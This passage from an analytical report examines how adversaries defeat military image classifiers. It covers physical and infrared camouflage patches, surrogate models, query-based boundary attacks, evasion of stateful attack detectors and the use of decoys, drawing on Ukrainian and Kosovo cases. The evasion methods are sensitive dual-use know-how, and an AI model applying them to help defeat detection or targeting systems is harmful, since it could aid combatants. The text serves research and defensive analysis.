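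More recent work has kept to similar conditions. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared patches placed on the roof, around the vehicle and on either side of it. The best placement in digital tests was not the best after printing, so an adversary can't rely on digital tests to choose between designs. *ARMOR* (2026), which develops a defense, uses a fixed camera above a street and excludes partly hidden cars and patches. That makes the test harder for the defender than one on a tree-lined road would be.

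Armies also have to make the patterns from materials that last outdoors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) criticizes earlier designs for being conspicuous or needing colors that are hard to reproduce with real pigments and textiles. Its patterns divide the surface into irregular patches and use a fixed palette, which makes them more like existing military camouflage.

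### Why color doesn't fool an infrared camera

A thermal camera records the radiation that objects emit because they are warm. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square meter of a surface emits

εσT⁴

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator and close to 0 for polished metal. At the same emissivity, a surface at 30 °C emits about 14% more than one at 20 °C.

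An opaque surface that emits poorly reflects well, so foil mostly shows the camera the heat of its surroundings. When the temperatures are close, the camera sees a temperature of about

surroundings + ε × (surface − surroundings)

On a vehicle at 30 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, ordinary paint with an emissivity of 0.95 appears to be at 29.5 °C, and foil with an emissivity of 0.1 appears to be at 21 °C. If the vehicle cools to 20 °C, the foil and the paint look the same.

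Ordinary paints of different colors have nearly the same emissivity at the wavelengths thermal cameras use. Red and white paint at the same temperature therefore look alike, and a zebra-striped truck looks much like a plain one at night. In strong sun, dark stripes can heat up more than white ones and appear faintly in the image.

An adversary has to arrange warm and cold areas to fool an infrared camera. It has fewer options than with paint because the image has one brightness channel instead of three colors, infrared cameras often have few pixels, and heat spreading through a material blurs the edges of a heated pattern.

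### Foil, cold packs and switchable panels

Three studies from 2026 tested such patterns physically, all on pedestrians. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, optimized the outline of a single piece of foil-covered insulation. They described the outline as a Fourier series, a sum of circular motions at different speeds:

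F(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k from −6 to 6

As t runs from 0 to 2π, F(t) traces a closed curve. The 13 coefficients cₖ are complex, so the program has only 26 real numbers to adjust. It adjusts them using the detector's gradient, with penalties for a large patch or a jagged edge.

A person with the patch then walked from 45 to 15 meters away. The table shows how often YOLOv3 missed that person at three thresholds.

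| Distance | Missed at threshold 0.1 | Missed at 0.3 | Missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

The patch worked best far away and failed up close, where the camera captured more of the person. RAND found the opposite, with distance destroying the detail in the pattern.

The threshold mattered just as much. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 would let the defender find the person in about nine frames out of ten, though with more false alarms. Yong and colleagues found that an earlier attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 10% at 0.6. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the threshold.

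In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used cold packs that stay at about 24 °C for up to 10 hours. They searched for one layout that would work on many people, using only the detector's scores and not its gradients. They put the packs inside a transparent raincoat, filmed the wearer from 4.8 to 8.4 meters away, and counted the attack as successful whenever the score fell below 0.5. It succeeded every time up to 6 meters, 85% of the time at 8.4 meters, and 92.59% of the time overall. The packs are cold only next to warmer clothing, so the method depends on the weather.

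Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, tested patterns that can change with the background. The team, mostly from China's National University of Defense Technology, first taped foil onto people in patterns computed for open country, cities or general use. They then built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes by 0.32 with a voltage of up to 2.5 volts in either direction. The table shows how often each one hid the wearer outdoors.

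| Material | Pattern | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | General | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Foil | For open country | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Foil | For cities | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable panel | For open country | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable panel | For cities | 68.6% | 56.3% |

A pattern made for the wrong background did much worse, which is a good reason to be able to switch patterns. But the panel showing the right pattern hid the wearer in 82.4% of cases in open country and 56.3% in the city, almost the same as a general foil pattern that never changes. The panel's coarser grid and weaker contrast seem to cancel most of the benefit of switching. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for "dynamic patches", but only the foil came close to that level in these tests.

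The panel's cells differed by 2–3 °C in the thermal image. With an emissivity change of 0.32, the formula above implies the panel was roughly 6–9 °C warmer than whatever it reflected. A vehicle with a running engine could provide that difference, but one left in the cold overnight might not.

None of the three studies tested a vehicle. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier design for infrared stickers on cars. The 2024 TNO study used infrared video of military vehicles, but its attack altered the images rather than the vehicles.

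### Digital and physical success compared

An attack's success in digital tests doesn't reliably predict its success in physical ones. RAND's patches almost always worked against one detector in digital tests but almost never in physical tests. The infrared attacks sometimes did better in physical tests. Hu and colleagues' method succeeded against YOLOv3 62% of the time on a public set of infrared images and 93% of the time on real people. Chen and colleagues' pattern succeeded 81% of the time on public images, 94% indoors and 53% in a city.

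The physical scores are probably higher because the physical tests were easier. The public images show many people in many poses and places, while in the physical tests the researchers chose the wearer, the place and a distance of a few meters. Chen and colleagues' basic physical test has 24 video sequences of 100 frames each, so its effective sample size is closer to 24 than to 2,400.

### Does a 99% disguise fail every 3.3 seconds?

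RAND also argued that even a very good patch would not protect a moving vehicle. If the patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues considered this enough for good software to track the vehicle.

They state in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors. But consecutive frames are correlated here, as they are in test footage, so a disguise that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the vehicle instead alternates between hidden and visible spells of random length, and is still hidden 99% of the time, the results depend on how long the visible spells last.

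| Average length of a visible spell | Average time from one spell to the next | Chance of at least one detection in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | Almost 100% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 46% |
| 10 seconds | About 17 minutes | 7% |
| The whole minute | Does not apply | 1% |

All four rows have the same 99% success rate per frame, so 3.3 seconds is the shortest plausible gap, not a typical one. Longer spells do have one advantage for the defender, because a visible spell of 10 seconds gives 300 detections in a row, while a single detection is hard to tell from a false alarm. A truck at 54 kilometers per hour travels 50 meters in 3.3 seconds, so linking isolated detections into a track would also be difficult on a busy road.

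Yong and colleagues' walking test is evidence of this clustering. At a threshold of 0.5, the person was hidden in 100% of frames in the farthest third of the walk and 31% in the nearest. The three distance bands average 73%. If every frame had an independent 73% chance of success, even 50 hidden frames in a row would occur less than once in a million tries.

Clustering can also work against the adversary, because the spells depend largely on distance and angle, which the defender can change. A drone that flies closer to a person with Yong and colleagues' patch will detect that person in most frames. One that climbs above 100 feet will detect RAND's Jeep about as often as if the Jeep had no patch. Against such a patch, the defender would do better to vary its distance and angle than to wait for a frame in which the detector happens to find the target.

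### What public detectors reveal about military ones

The detectors in these studies are public designs, and most were trained on public images. Military detectors may be similar. Hartnett and colleagues expect many practical systems to start from a ready-made network and add a modest amount of relevant training, as theirs did. Du and colleagues note that an adversary might know the detector completely if the defender used open-source software.

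Attack success rates vary widely between detectors. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5 but only 24% against the newer YOLOv8. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded 90% of the time against Faster R-CNN on one dataset and 20% against DETR, which uses a different kind of network. Newer detectors can still be vulnerable, since Yong and colleagues report high success against YOLOv8 with their own method.

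Military sensors differ from those in these studies more than the software does. Chen and colleagues' panel works at wavelengths of 8–14 micrometers, and they list as a limitation that it has no effect on mid-wave cameras, which record 3–5 micrometers. The TNO recordings of military vehicles came from a mid-wave camera at least a kilometer away, while the infrared attacks on person detection worked at 2 to 45 meters. Long lenses make up for much of the distance, but haze and blur increase with range, and none of these studies measured their effect on a physical patch.

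A military defender may also combine several frames, other sensors and a human analyst, which would make hiding harder than in a test on single images. But if the detector was trained on few pictures of enemy launchers, hiding one from it may take little effort.

These studies are better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they succeed. Du and colleagues showed that a printed sheet can greatly lower a detector's score for a real car seen from the air. RAND's negative result is much harder to generalize, because the team tried only one attack method, with patches at the wrong scale.

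## How an adversary learns where a fielded classifier fails

Most of the strongest laboratory attacks assume the adversary has a complete copy of the detector, but an army rarely starts with one. It has to work out what the other side's software recognizes and where it fails, using public material, captured equipment, or tests in which it shows the system something and watches the reaction. The more it learns, the closer it can get to a best response, meaning the disguise that most degrades the fielded classifier's performance.

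### Building a stand-in from public material

An adversary without access to the real classifier can train a surrogate model and hope that attacks that fool the surrogate also fool the real one. Much of what it needs is public, including the MSTAR radar images, the xView satellite images and common detector designs. Developers of the real classifier often start from the same material. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, Russian developers adapt open models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. These are best known as language models, so this is evidence of how Russian developers work, not of what runs on their drones.

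To find out how much more detailed knowledge helps an adversary, Zhang and colleagues at RAND trained a small network on CIFAR-10 to represent the defender's classifier. It classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then simulated attacks by five adversaries, each with different knowledge of the network. Each adversary computed the gradient on its own copy of the network or a surrogate, moved every pixel one fixed step in the direction that raised the loss, and tested the altered images on the defender's network.

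| What the adversary knows | Drop in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the learned parameters | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 63 points | 10% |
| Network design only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

An adversary with the data and the design made the classifier useless without seeing its parameters, since guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. An adversary who knew neither still did about 85% as much damage as one who knew everything. Knowing just the data or just the design added two or three points to the damage, which could be partly chance, while knowing both added eight.

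The surrogate in the 63-point result had the same design and training data as the defender's network but different parameters. Retraining a classifier from scratch on the same data produces a network that differs from the old one in the same way. If the result holds for larger systems, routine retraining without new data would barely weaken a disguise computed against the old version.

Zhang and colleagues' results may not hold for fielded military classifiers. They warn that results may vary from case to case, and recommend that the Department of Defense run similar tests on its production models. Their test used one small network, one simple attack and tiny photographs, and the adversary could change every pixel. Even the adversary who knew neither the data nor the design had training images of the same ten kinds of object. When the researchers heavily blurred this adversary's images to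 imitate a different sensor, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 20% instead of 18%.

Blurring is a mild version of that problem. The TNO patterns and the computed radar scatterers lost more than half their effect on networks they weren't designed for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) lists two drawbacks of surrogates that fit these results better. The adversary's training data must closely resemble the defender's, and imitating a complicated model takes a lot of computing. Collecting infrared video like the other side's is much harder than collecting pictures of cats like someone else's.

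### What examiners found in recovered drones

Armies often recover enemy drones that ran out of fuel, lost their signal or failed to explode, with the computers still intact. The best-documented recent case comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine where a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for an operator's signals in the wreckage from this and other attacks. The drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars.

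Ukrainian officials said the Russian drone's computer was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and, from the code, which targets its makers had trained it to recognize, such as propane tanks. In classifier terminology, Russia is the defender here because it fielded the software, and Ukraine is the adversary studying it.

Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who described what the software looks for but gave no failure rate.

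Even a list of target classes is useful because it shows which objects need hiding, but computing a disguise also requires the network's parameters. A drone that receives no signals has to run its network on board, so the parameters were probably on the computer, though the officials did not say whether they had extracted them. If the officials did extract them, they could buy the same computer from a reseller, run the software on it, and test as many images as they liked.

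Other published examinations have dealt mainly with hardware. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the computer inside the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said uses AI to search for and select targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that this computer was also built around a Jetson Orin. CSIS judged that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous because it lacks the parts an operator would need to control it, has enough computing power for recognition software, and behaves in flight as if it chooses its own targets. These findings don't show where the software fails, but they do narrow the adversary's guesses about the network, since a small computer can run only a network of limited size at useful speed.

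Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a simpler drone that guides itself automatically in the last stage of flight. Ukrainian jamming in the Kherson region brought it down before it locked on to a target, and the commander of the unit that analyzed it published his findings on YouTube.

Reconstructing Russian drone technology can take months or even years, according to researchers at a Ukrainian defense institute interviewed for The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*. Some chips arrive with their markings scratched off, and some are nearly impossible to decipher without information that the manufacturers won't share. The researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can introduce further changes after two or three.

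So one or two newer versions may be flying by the time a countermeasure is ready. This doesn't conflict with RAND's estimate of days to weeks, which was for a software fix to a known attack, while the institute's figure is for whole aircraft. How quickly knowledge of a classifier goes out of date depends on whether the newer versions have different recognition software. A recovered drone may also be unrepresentative, since some have the letter "E" on their tail fins, which the researchers think stands for "experiment".

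### Finding a boundary from yes-or-no answers

An adversary can also learn from a classifier's answers. In a decision-based attack, the adversary submits inputs and sees only the final label, not the score or the model. Researchers designed these attacks for online services that keep their models private. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) note that the attacks also suit a device in the attacker's hands whose hardware protects the model. Encrypting a drone's computer would therefore not stop someone who has the drone in working order from showing pictures to its camera.

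Suppose the adversary has one image that the classifier flags and another that it doesn't. The classifier's answer changes somewhere on the line between them. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the change, and the adversary can then test the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each test halves the remaining length, so ten tests locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

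The crossing is usually far from the original image, so the adversary looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. It tries small random changes near the crossing and notes which ones the classifier flags. The results give a rough estimate of the gradient, which an adversary with the model could compute directly. The adversary moves in the estimated direction and repeats the process. Each output carries at most one bit of information, so the method needs many queries.

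The original attack of this kind took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later methods cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of these attacks on an ImageNet classifier. They measured how many queries each attack needed to shrink the median change to a set size, and what share of those queries the classifier flagged, meaning it gave the label the adversary wanted to avoid.

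| Attack | Size of change reached | Median queries per image | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack (the original) | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 distance of 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per value | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | 8/255 per value | 328 | 74% |

The original attack needs far fewer than 100,000 queries here, probably because the changes to the image could be larger. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts the practical limit for many real services at a few hundred to a few thousand queries, and tests methods that use fewer than 1,000. All these figures are for altering a single image. A disguise for a vehicle has to work from many angles and distances, so each trial would take several images.

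### When detected queries are expensive

Counting all queries equally makes sense if each one incurs the same small fee. It makes less sense if a flagged query gets the attacker's account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a different measure:

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

By this measure, halving the interval is often a poor way to find the boundary, because about half of the queries land on the flagged side. The researchers compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which takes many drops but breaks only one egg. With two eggs, it is quicker to go up in large steps until the first breaks, then search the last interval in small steps.

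The table applies this to a line divided into 1,000 steps. A basic query costs 1 unit, and the extra costs are invented. The totals for the two step-by-step searches are maximums.

| Search method | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag adds 10 | Cost if a flag adds 100 | Cost if a flag adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 10 | about 5 | 60 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Large steps, then small | up to 63 | 2 | 83 | 263 | 2,063 |
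| Small steps only | up to 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks to follow this principle. Their version of RayS reached changes of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but made two to three times as many queries in total. The trade-off was much less attractive for the ℓ2 distance, where the stealthiest attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. It would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) generalizes the idea with attacks that an adversary can tune to any such ratio.

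They also tried both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The stealthy version needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the original needed 172. A change of that size is four times the usual limit and visible to people. The researchers think this detector was harder to fool because it accepts only ordinary image files, which round each value to one of 256 levels, so many small changes disappear. Paint seen through a distant camera would lose far more detail than this rounding removes.

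### Asking questions on a battlefield

On a battlefield, a flagged query may be a truck that a drone destroys, so an adversary could lose 79 trucks finding a single disguise that takes 79 flagged queries. Decoys are cheaper to lose, but testing them helps the adversary learn how the software treats real vehicles only if the two look alike to the sensor.

The answers are also noisy. Suppose drones attack 20% of plain trucks on one road, and a new disguise that defeats the software would cut this only to 5%, because people still spot some trucks. To tell these rates apart by the usual statistical standards, the adversary needs about 75 trips with each kind of truck, and would lose about 15 plain trucks and four disguised ones. A laboratory attack gets the equivalent answer from one query. If each of RayS's 328 queries took 75 trips, the attack would need about 25,000 trips.

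An adversary in the field therefore can't run the published query attacks with vehicles. It can compare a few very different disguises, and the changing paint on Russian trucks looks roughly like that. A captured drone removes these obstacles, because the adversary can test its classifier indoors and get clear results at once, without losses.

The defender can also watch for repeated probing. Stateful detection systems keep a record of past queries and search it for groups of similar ones. One such system, Blacklight, stores short digital fingerprints of parts of each image and raises an alarm when a new image shares too many of them with an old one. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight with a modified attack. Other attackers add random changes to each query, and an attacker with several accounts can get past defenses that check each account separately.

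Lee and colleagues' method adds a second check, on how the classifier's scores change over time. Each query in an attack depends on the earlier answers, so the scores should follow a pattern. In their tests, the method detected all the attack sequences, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%. An earlier method detected 97% of them, with a false alarm rate of 42%. A rate of 6% is still high if attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, about 60 innocent sequences raise an alarm for each attack.

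Military video could make this worse. Lee and colleagues recognize that ordinary surveillance footage contains many similar frames, but expect the second check not to flag it because the scores on clean frames should be independent. However, a classifier tends to get consecutive frames of one vehicle all right or all wrong, and its score for a truck may fall steadily as the truck drives away. Their assumption needs testing on such footage.

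Neither check helps unless the defender receives the record. A drone without an antenna can't report what it saw, so the side that launched it would not notice an opponent testing it with one disguise after another. That side also would not learn about tests on a captured copy.

### Provocation as reconnaissance

An adversary can get information by provoking a reaction. For example, an air defense battery that fires at a decoy reveals its position. According to ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press report, one type of Russian decoy drone carries a live camera, which lets Russia locate Ukrainian air defenses and relay their positions in the last moments before the drone is lost.

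A smaller case comes from Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Maurin, who took part in the fighting there, describes making a fake radio call on the night of January 5, 2025. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench the next day, but their command post did not know whether the Russians had already taken it. Maurin knew that Russian forces were listening, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

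Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leave a bunker with a third, unarmed person and check the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians held the position, had intercepted the call, and apparently had a prisoner. He learned this with a single call, without risking a soldier in the trench.

This worked because the reaction was quick, visible and hard to explain in any other way. An automated targeting system's reactions may have none of these advantages. If the software flags a false vehicle and an analyst dismisses it, the adversary sees nothing and may wrongly conclude that the software missed it. If a drone attacks, the adversary may not know whether the software or a person picked the target. A defender who suspects a provocation can also hold fire or react in a misleading way.

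Maurin fooled soldiers, and he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. The episode is good evidence that provocation can reveal what an opponent knows and where it is, but it is no evidence that anyone has mapped a military classifier's errors this way.

### Why reliability can fall while the software stays the same

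A classifier can legitimately pass its acceptance test and become much less reliable within months, even if its code stays the same. This happens because the adversary learns which inputs the classifier handles badly and uses them in place of inputs it handles well.

The mix of targets can shift toward those the classifier misses even if the adversary learns nothing. Suppose the adversary has 100 trucks, of which 90 have standard paint that the classifier misses 2% of the time, and ten have unusual paint that it misses 60% of the time. The average miss rate is 7.8%. If drones search the area ten times, each time destroying 30% of the trucks they detect, and the adversary replaces none, about three trucks of each kind survive. The miss rate on the survivors is 31%, because the drones destroyed a larger share of the trucks that the classifier detects well. If the adversary notices which paint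 survives and puts it on every truck, the miss rate rises to 60%.

The defender may not see this happen. Its count of detections will fall, but it would also fall if there were fewer trucks left. Repeating the acceptance test on recent images can reveal the problem only if the images come from something that finds vehicles independently of the classifier, such as another sensor, ground reports, or analysts who search randomly chosen areas where the software raised no alarm. If the test set is built from vehicles that the classifier found, recall will look almost perfect, because the vehicles it missed are not in the set.

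## Decoys, false alarms and the adversary's control of how common real targets are

An adversary can also defeat a classifier without hiding anything, by putting out many objects that look like targets. The classifier may still flag most of the real targets, but with enough decoys the defender can't tell which alarms to act on. Decoys also make the mix of objects different from the one testers chose for measuring detection and false alarms.

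### How precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a classifier examines N objects, and a share π of them are real targets. It raises an alarm on a share d of the targets, its detection rate, and on a share f of everything else, its false alarm rate. That gives N × π × d correct alarms and N × (1 − π) × f false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

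precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause, here a real target, given evidence of it, here an alarm. The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that an object is a target by d/f, where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If the classifier detects 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 1% of other objects, an alarm multiplies the odds by 90.

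| Prevalence | Odds of a target before the alarm | Odds after the alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.91 to 1 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Testers set the prevalence when they assemble the test set and have good reason to include many targets. At a prevalence of 0.1%, collecting the 299 targets needed for a zero-failure test of 99% detection would require examining about 299,000 objects. Precision measured on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in the field. Testers can correct for this by reporting d and f separately and applying the formula to the prevalence they expect, but the adversary has some control over that prevalence.

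### Ninety decoys and twenty checks

Suppose a search area holds 1,000 objects, 10 of which are missile launchers. A classifier flags 9 of the launchers and about 10 of the 990 other objects, so its precision is 48%. If the adversary moves five launchers into tunnels, precision falls to 31%, even with no decoys.

Now suppose all ten launchers stay in the open and the adversary adds 90 decoys, and the classifier mistakes 60% of the decoys for launchers. The 54 extra false alarms bring the total to about 73 alarms, of which 9 are correct, so the classifier's precision is 12%.

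Prevalence has barely changed, from 1% to 0.9%. The false alarm rate f has changed much more, from 1% to 5.9%, because the new objects look like launchers. Ninety more ordinary trucks would have added about one false alarm. A tester who updated the prevalence but kept the old false alarm rate would predict a precision of 45%.

The detection rate is still 90%, so the harm depends on what the defender does with the alarms. Suppose analysts check each alarm before anyone acts on it, and have time for 20 checks. Before the decoys arrived, they could check all 19 alarms and find 9 launchers. Now there are 73 alarms, and if they choose 20 at random, they find about 2.5 launchers on average. The defender now misses about 75% of the launchers instead of 10%, although the adversary hasn't disguised any of them.

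Analysts could check the highest-scoring alarms first, but this helps only if launchers tend to score higher than decoys. An adversary with a captured copy of the classifier could adjust its decoys until they score at least as high.

In the scenario for their 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe how decoys would occupy the defender's reviewers, possibly until the defender had to ignore the software altogether. They left this tactic for future work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

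### What the defender can change

The defender can raise the decision threshold, require a second sensor to agree, or carry out more checks. The next table applies each choice to the launcher example, using invented numbers. With the higher threshold, the classifier flags 70% of launchers, 40% of decoys and 0.2% of other objects. Of the objects the first sensor flags, the second confirms 90% of the launchers, 20% of the decoys and 10% of the other false alarms.

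| Choice | Alarms with decoys present | Launchers found, decoys present | Launchers found, no decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 20 checks | 73 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Higher threshold, 20 checks | 45 | 3.1 | 7 |
| Second sensor must agree, 20 checks | 20 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| No change, 73 checks | 73 | 9 | 9 |

Raising the threshold helps little here and means missing two more launchers whenever there are no decoys. It helps only if it cuts total alarms by a larger factor than it cuts detections, and alarms from good decoys fall at about the same rate as detections of real launchers.

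The second sensor does much better, because a decoy that looks right to a camera may be cold or return the wrong radar echo. But a launcher must now set off both sensors, so the adversary can hide it by defeating either one. If heat screens cut the second sensor's confirmation rate for launchers from 90% to 40%, the analysts find only 3.6 launchers. The adversary can also put heaters in its decoys to fool a heat sensor.

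On paper, more checks do not mean more missed launchers, but they take time. If each check takes 15 minutes, 73 checks take about 18 hours of work instead of 5 hours, and a launcher can leave before anyone reaches its alarm. The adversary can add to this work, since every 33 extra decoys require 20 more checks.

### The price of a decoy and the price of a response

Decoys have diminishing returns. In the launcher example with 20 random checks, the first 30 decoys cut the number of launchers found from 9 to 4.9, saving one launcher for about every 7 decoys. The next 60 cut it to 2.5, saving one for every 25. The adversary should keep adding decoys as long as saving one more launcher costs less than the launcher is worth. If a decoy costs $50,000 and a launcher is worth $5 million, both invented figures, it should stop at about 140 decoys.

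When a defender fires at alarms without checking them, each decoy costs the defender, on average, the price of a shot times the probability of mistaking the decoy for a real target. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices the Gerbera, a Russian decoy drone, at $2,000 to $3,000 and the Shahed-136 attack drone it imitates at $50,000 to $70,000. Maurin gives a looser upper limit of $10,000 for Russian decoys and says a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

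Suppose a decoy costs $2,500, the defender mistakes it for a real target and fires 60% of the time, and each shot costs $500,000. The defender spends an average of $300,000 on each decoy, 120 times its price. If the defender used the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that Maurin prices at $2,500, the average would fall to $1,500, less than the decoy's price.

Cheap interceptors make a classifier's precision matter less. Ignoring misses, a shot is worth taking if the probability that the object is armed, multiplied by the damage it would do, is greater than the price of the shot. If an armed drone would do $1 million of damage, a $500,000 interceptor is worth firing only when that probability is above 50%. For a $2,500 interceptor the threshold is 0.25%, so the defender hardly needs to tell armed drones from decoys, provided it has enough interceptors.

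### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoys along with its attack drones. According to Maurin, the Gerbera decoy is made of foam and the Parodiya decoy of wood. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back toward their source and makes a small drone look about as large on radar as a Shahed.

Estimates of the decoys' share have varied. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gave an early estimate that only about a third of recorded launches were Shaheds, but called this number extremely uncertain. The later counts in the table come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), the same institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, and Ukrainian General Staff figures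 in LB.ua's *Генштаб* (2026).

| Period | Drones launched | Strike drones | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 3,065 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 4,335 | 34% |
| November 22–28, 2026 | Over 1,900 | At least 1,126 | At most about 41% |

The November figure is an upper limit on the decoy share because the General Staff separated out only the jet-powered Shaheds, so the remaining drones included both decoys and ordinary Shaheds. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an independent analyst's estimate of 30–40% for May. Frontliner gives 35–40% for large raids and reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, which would make decoys 45% of the total.

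If 40% of the drones are decoys and the defender shoots at everything, 60% of its targets are armed, far more than the 12% in the launcher example. The defender engages about 1.7 drones for each armed one, so decoys raise its interceptor cost per armed drone by about two-thirds.

Decoys also distort the success rate. Ukraine reported stopping about 83% of all drones in that November week, with rates of 77.4% for jet-powered Shaheds and 91% for the rest. The 91% combines decoys with ordinary Shaheds, so it doesn't show how many of the armed drones in that group got through.

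Jet drones are harder to shoot down, but slow decoys probably protect them less because radar can measure speed. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, the jet models fly at up to 600 kilometers per hour. Russia launched more than 4,000 jet drones in October 2026, along with 4,740 propeller-driven drones.

The same article describes a problem for defenders that have learned to recognize and ignore decoys. Ukraine's military intelligence says that Russia has built an enlarged Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead. Suppose an armed Gerbera would do $250,000 of damage and an interceptor costs $2,500. Ignoring Gerberas then costs more on average than intercepting them if more than one in 100 is armed. The armed version has a 3-meter wingspan, so a good enough sensor might tell it from the smaller, unarmed one. Otherwise, a few armed Gerberas make all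 the unarmed ones more effective as decoys.

None of these figures measures how often software mistakes a decoy for a Shahed. Maurin hypothesizes that a decoy may work at first and then fail once the defender has trained its system on confirmed examples.

Evidence from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran is even more limited. Griessel (2026), in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, reports that current conflicts have led Raytheon to resume production of the MALD, a small air-launched decoy. The MALD receives a radar's pulses, then splits, delays and alters them so that the echo resembles a full-sized aircraft's. Griessel gives no figures on its use or success against Iran, and reliable ones don't seem to be public.

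### Counting decoys in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, partly to stop its army's attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Pilots had to identify the army's vehicles by eye, and Yugoslav forces set out decoys. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes flying an A-10 attack aircraft above 10,000 feet to stay beyond the reach of air defenses, and seeing more decoys as the war went on. A Yugoslav official quoted in The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* claimed that missile crews fired, moved their batteries out and put mock-ups in their place for NATO to bomb.

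How many vehicles NATO hit is still in dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the competing counts.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
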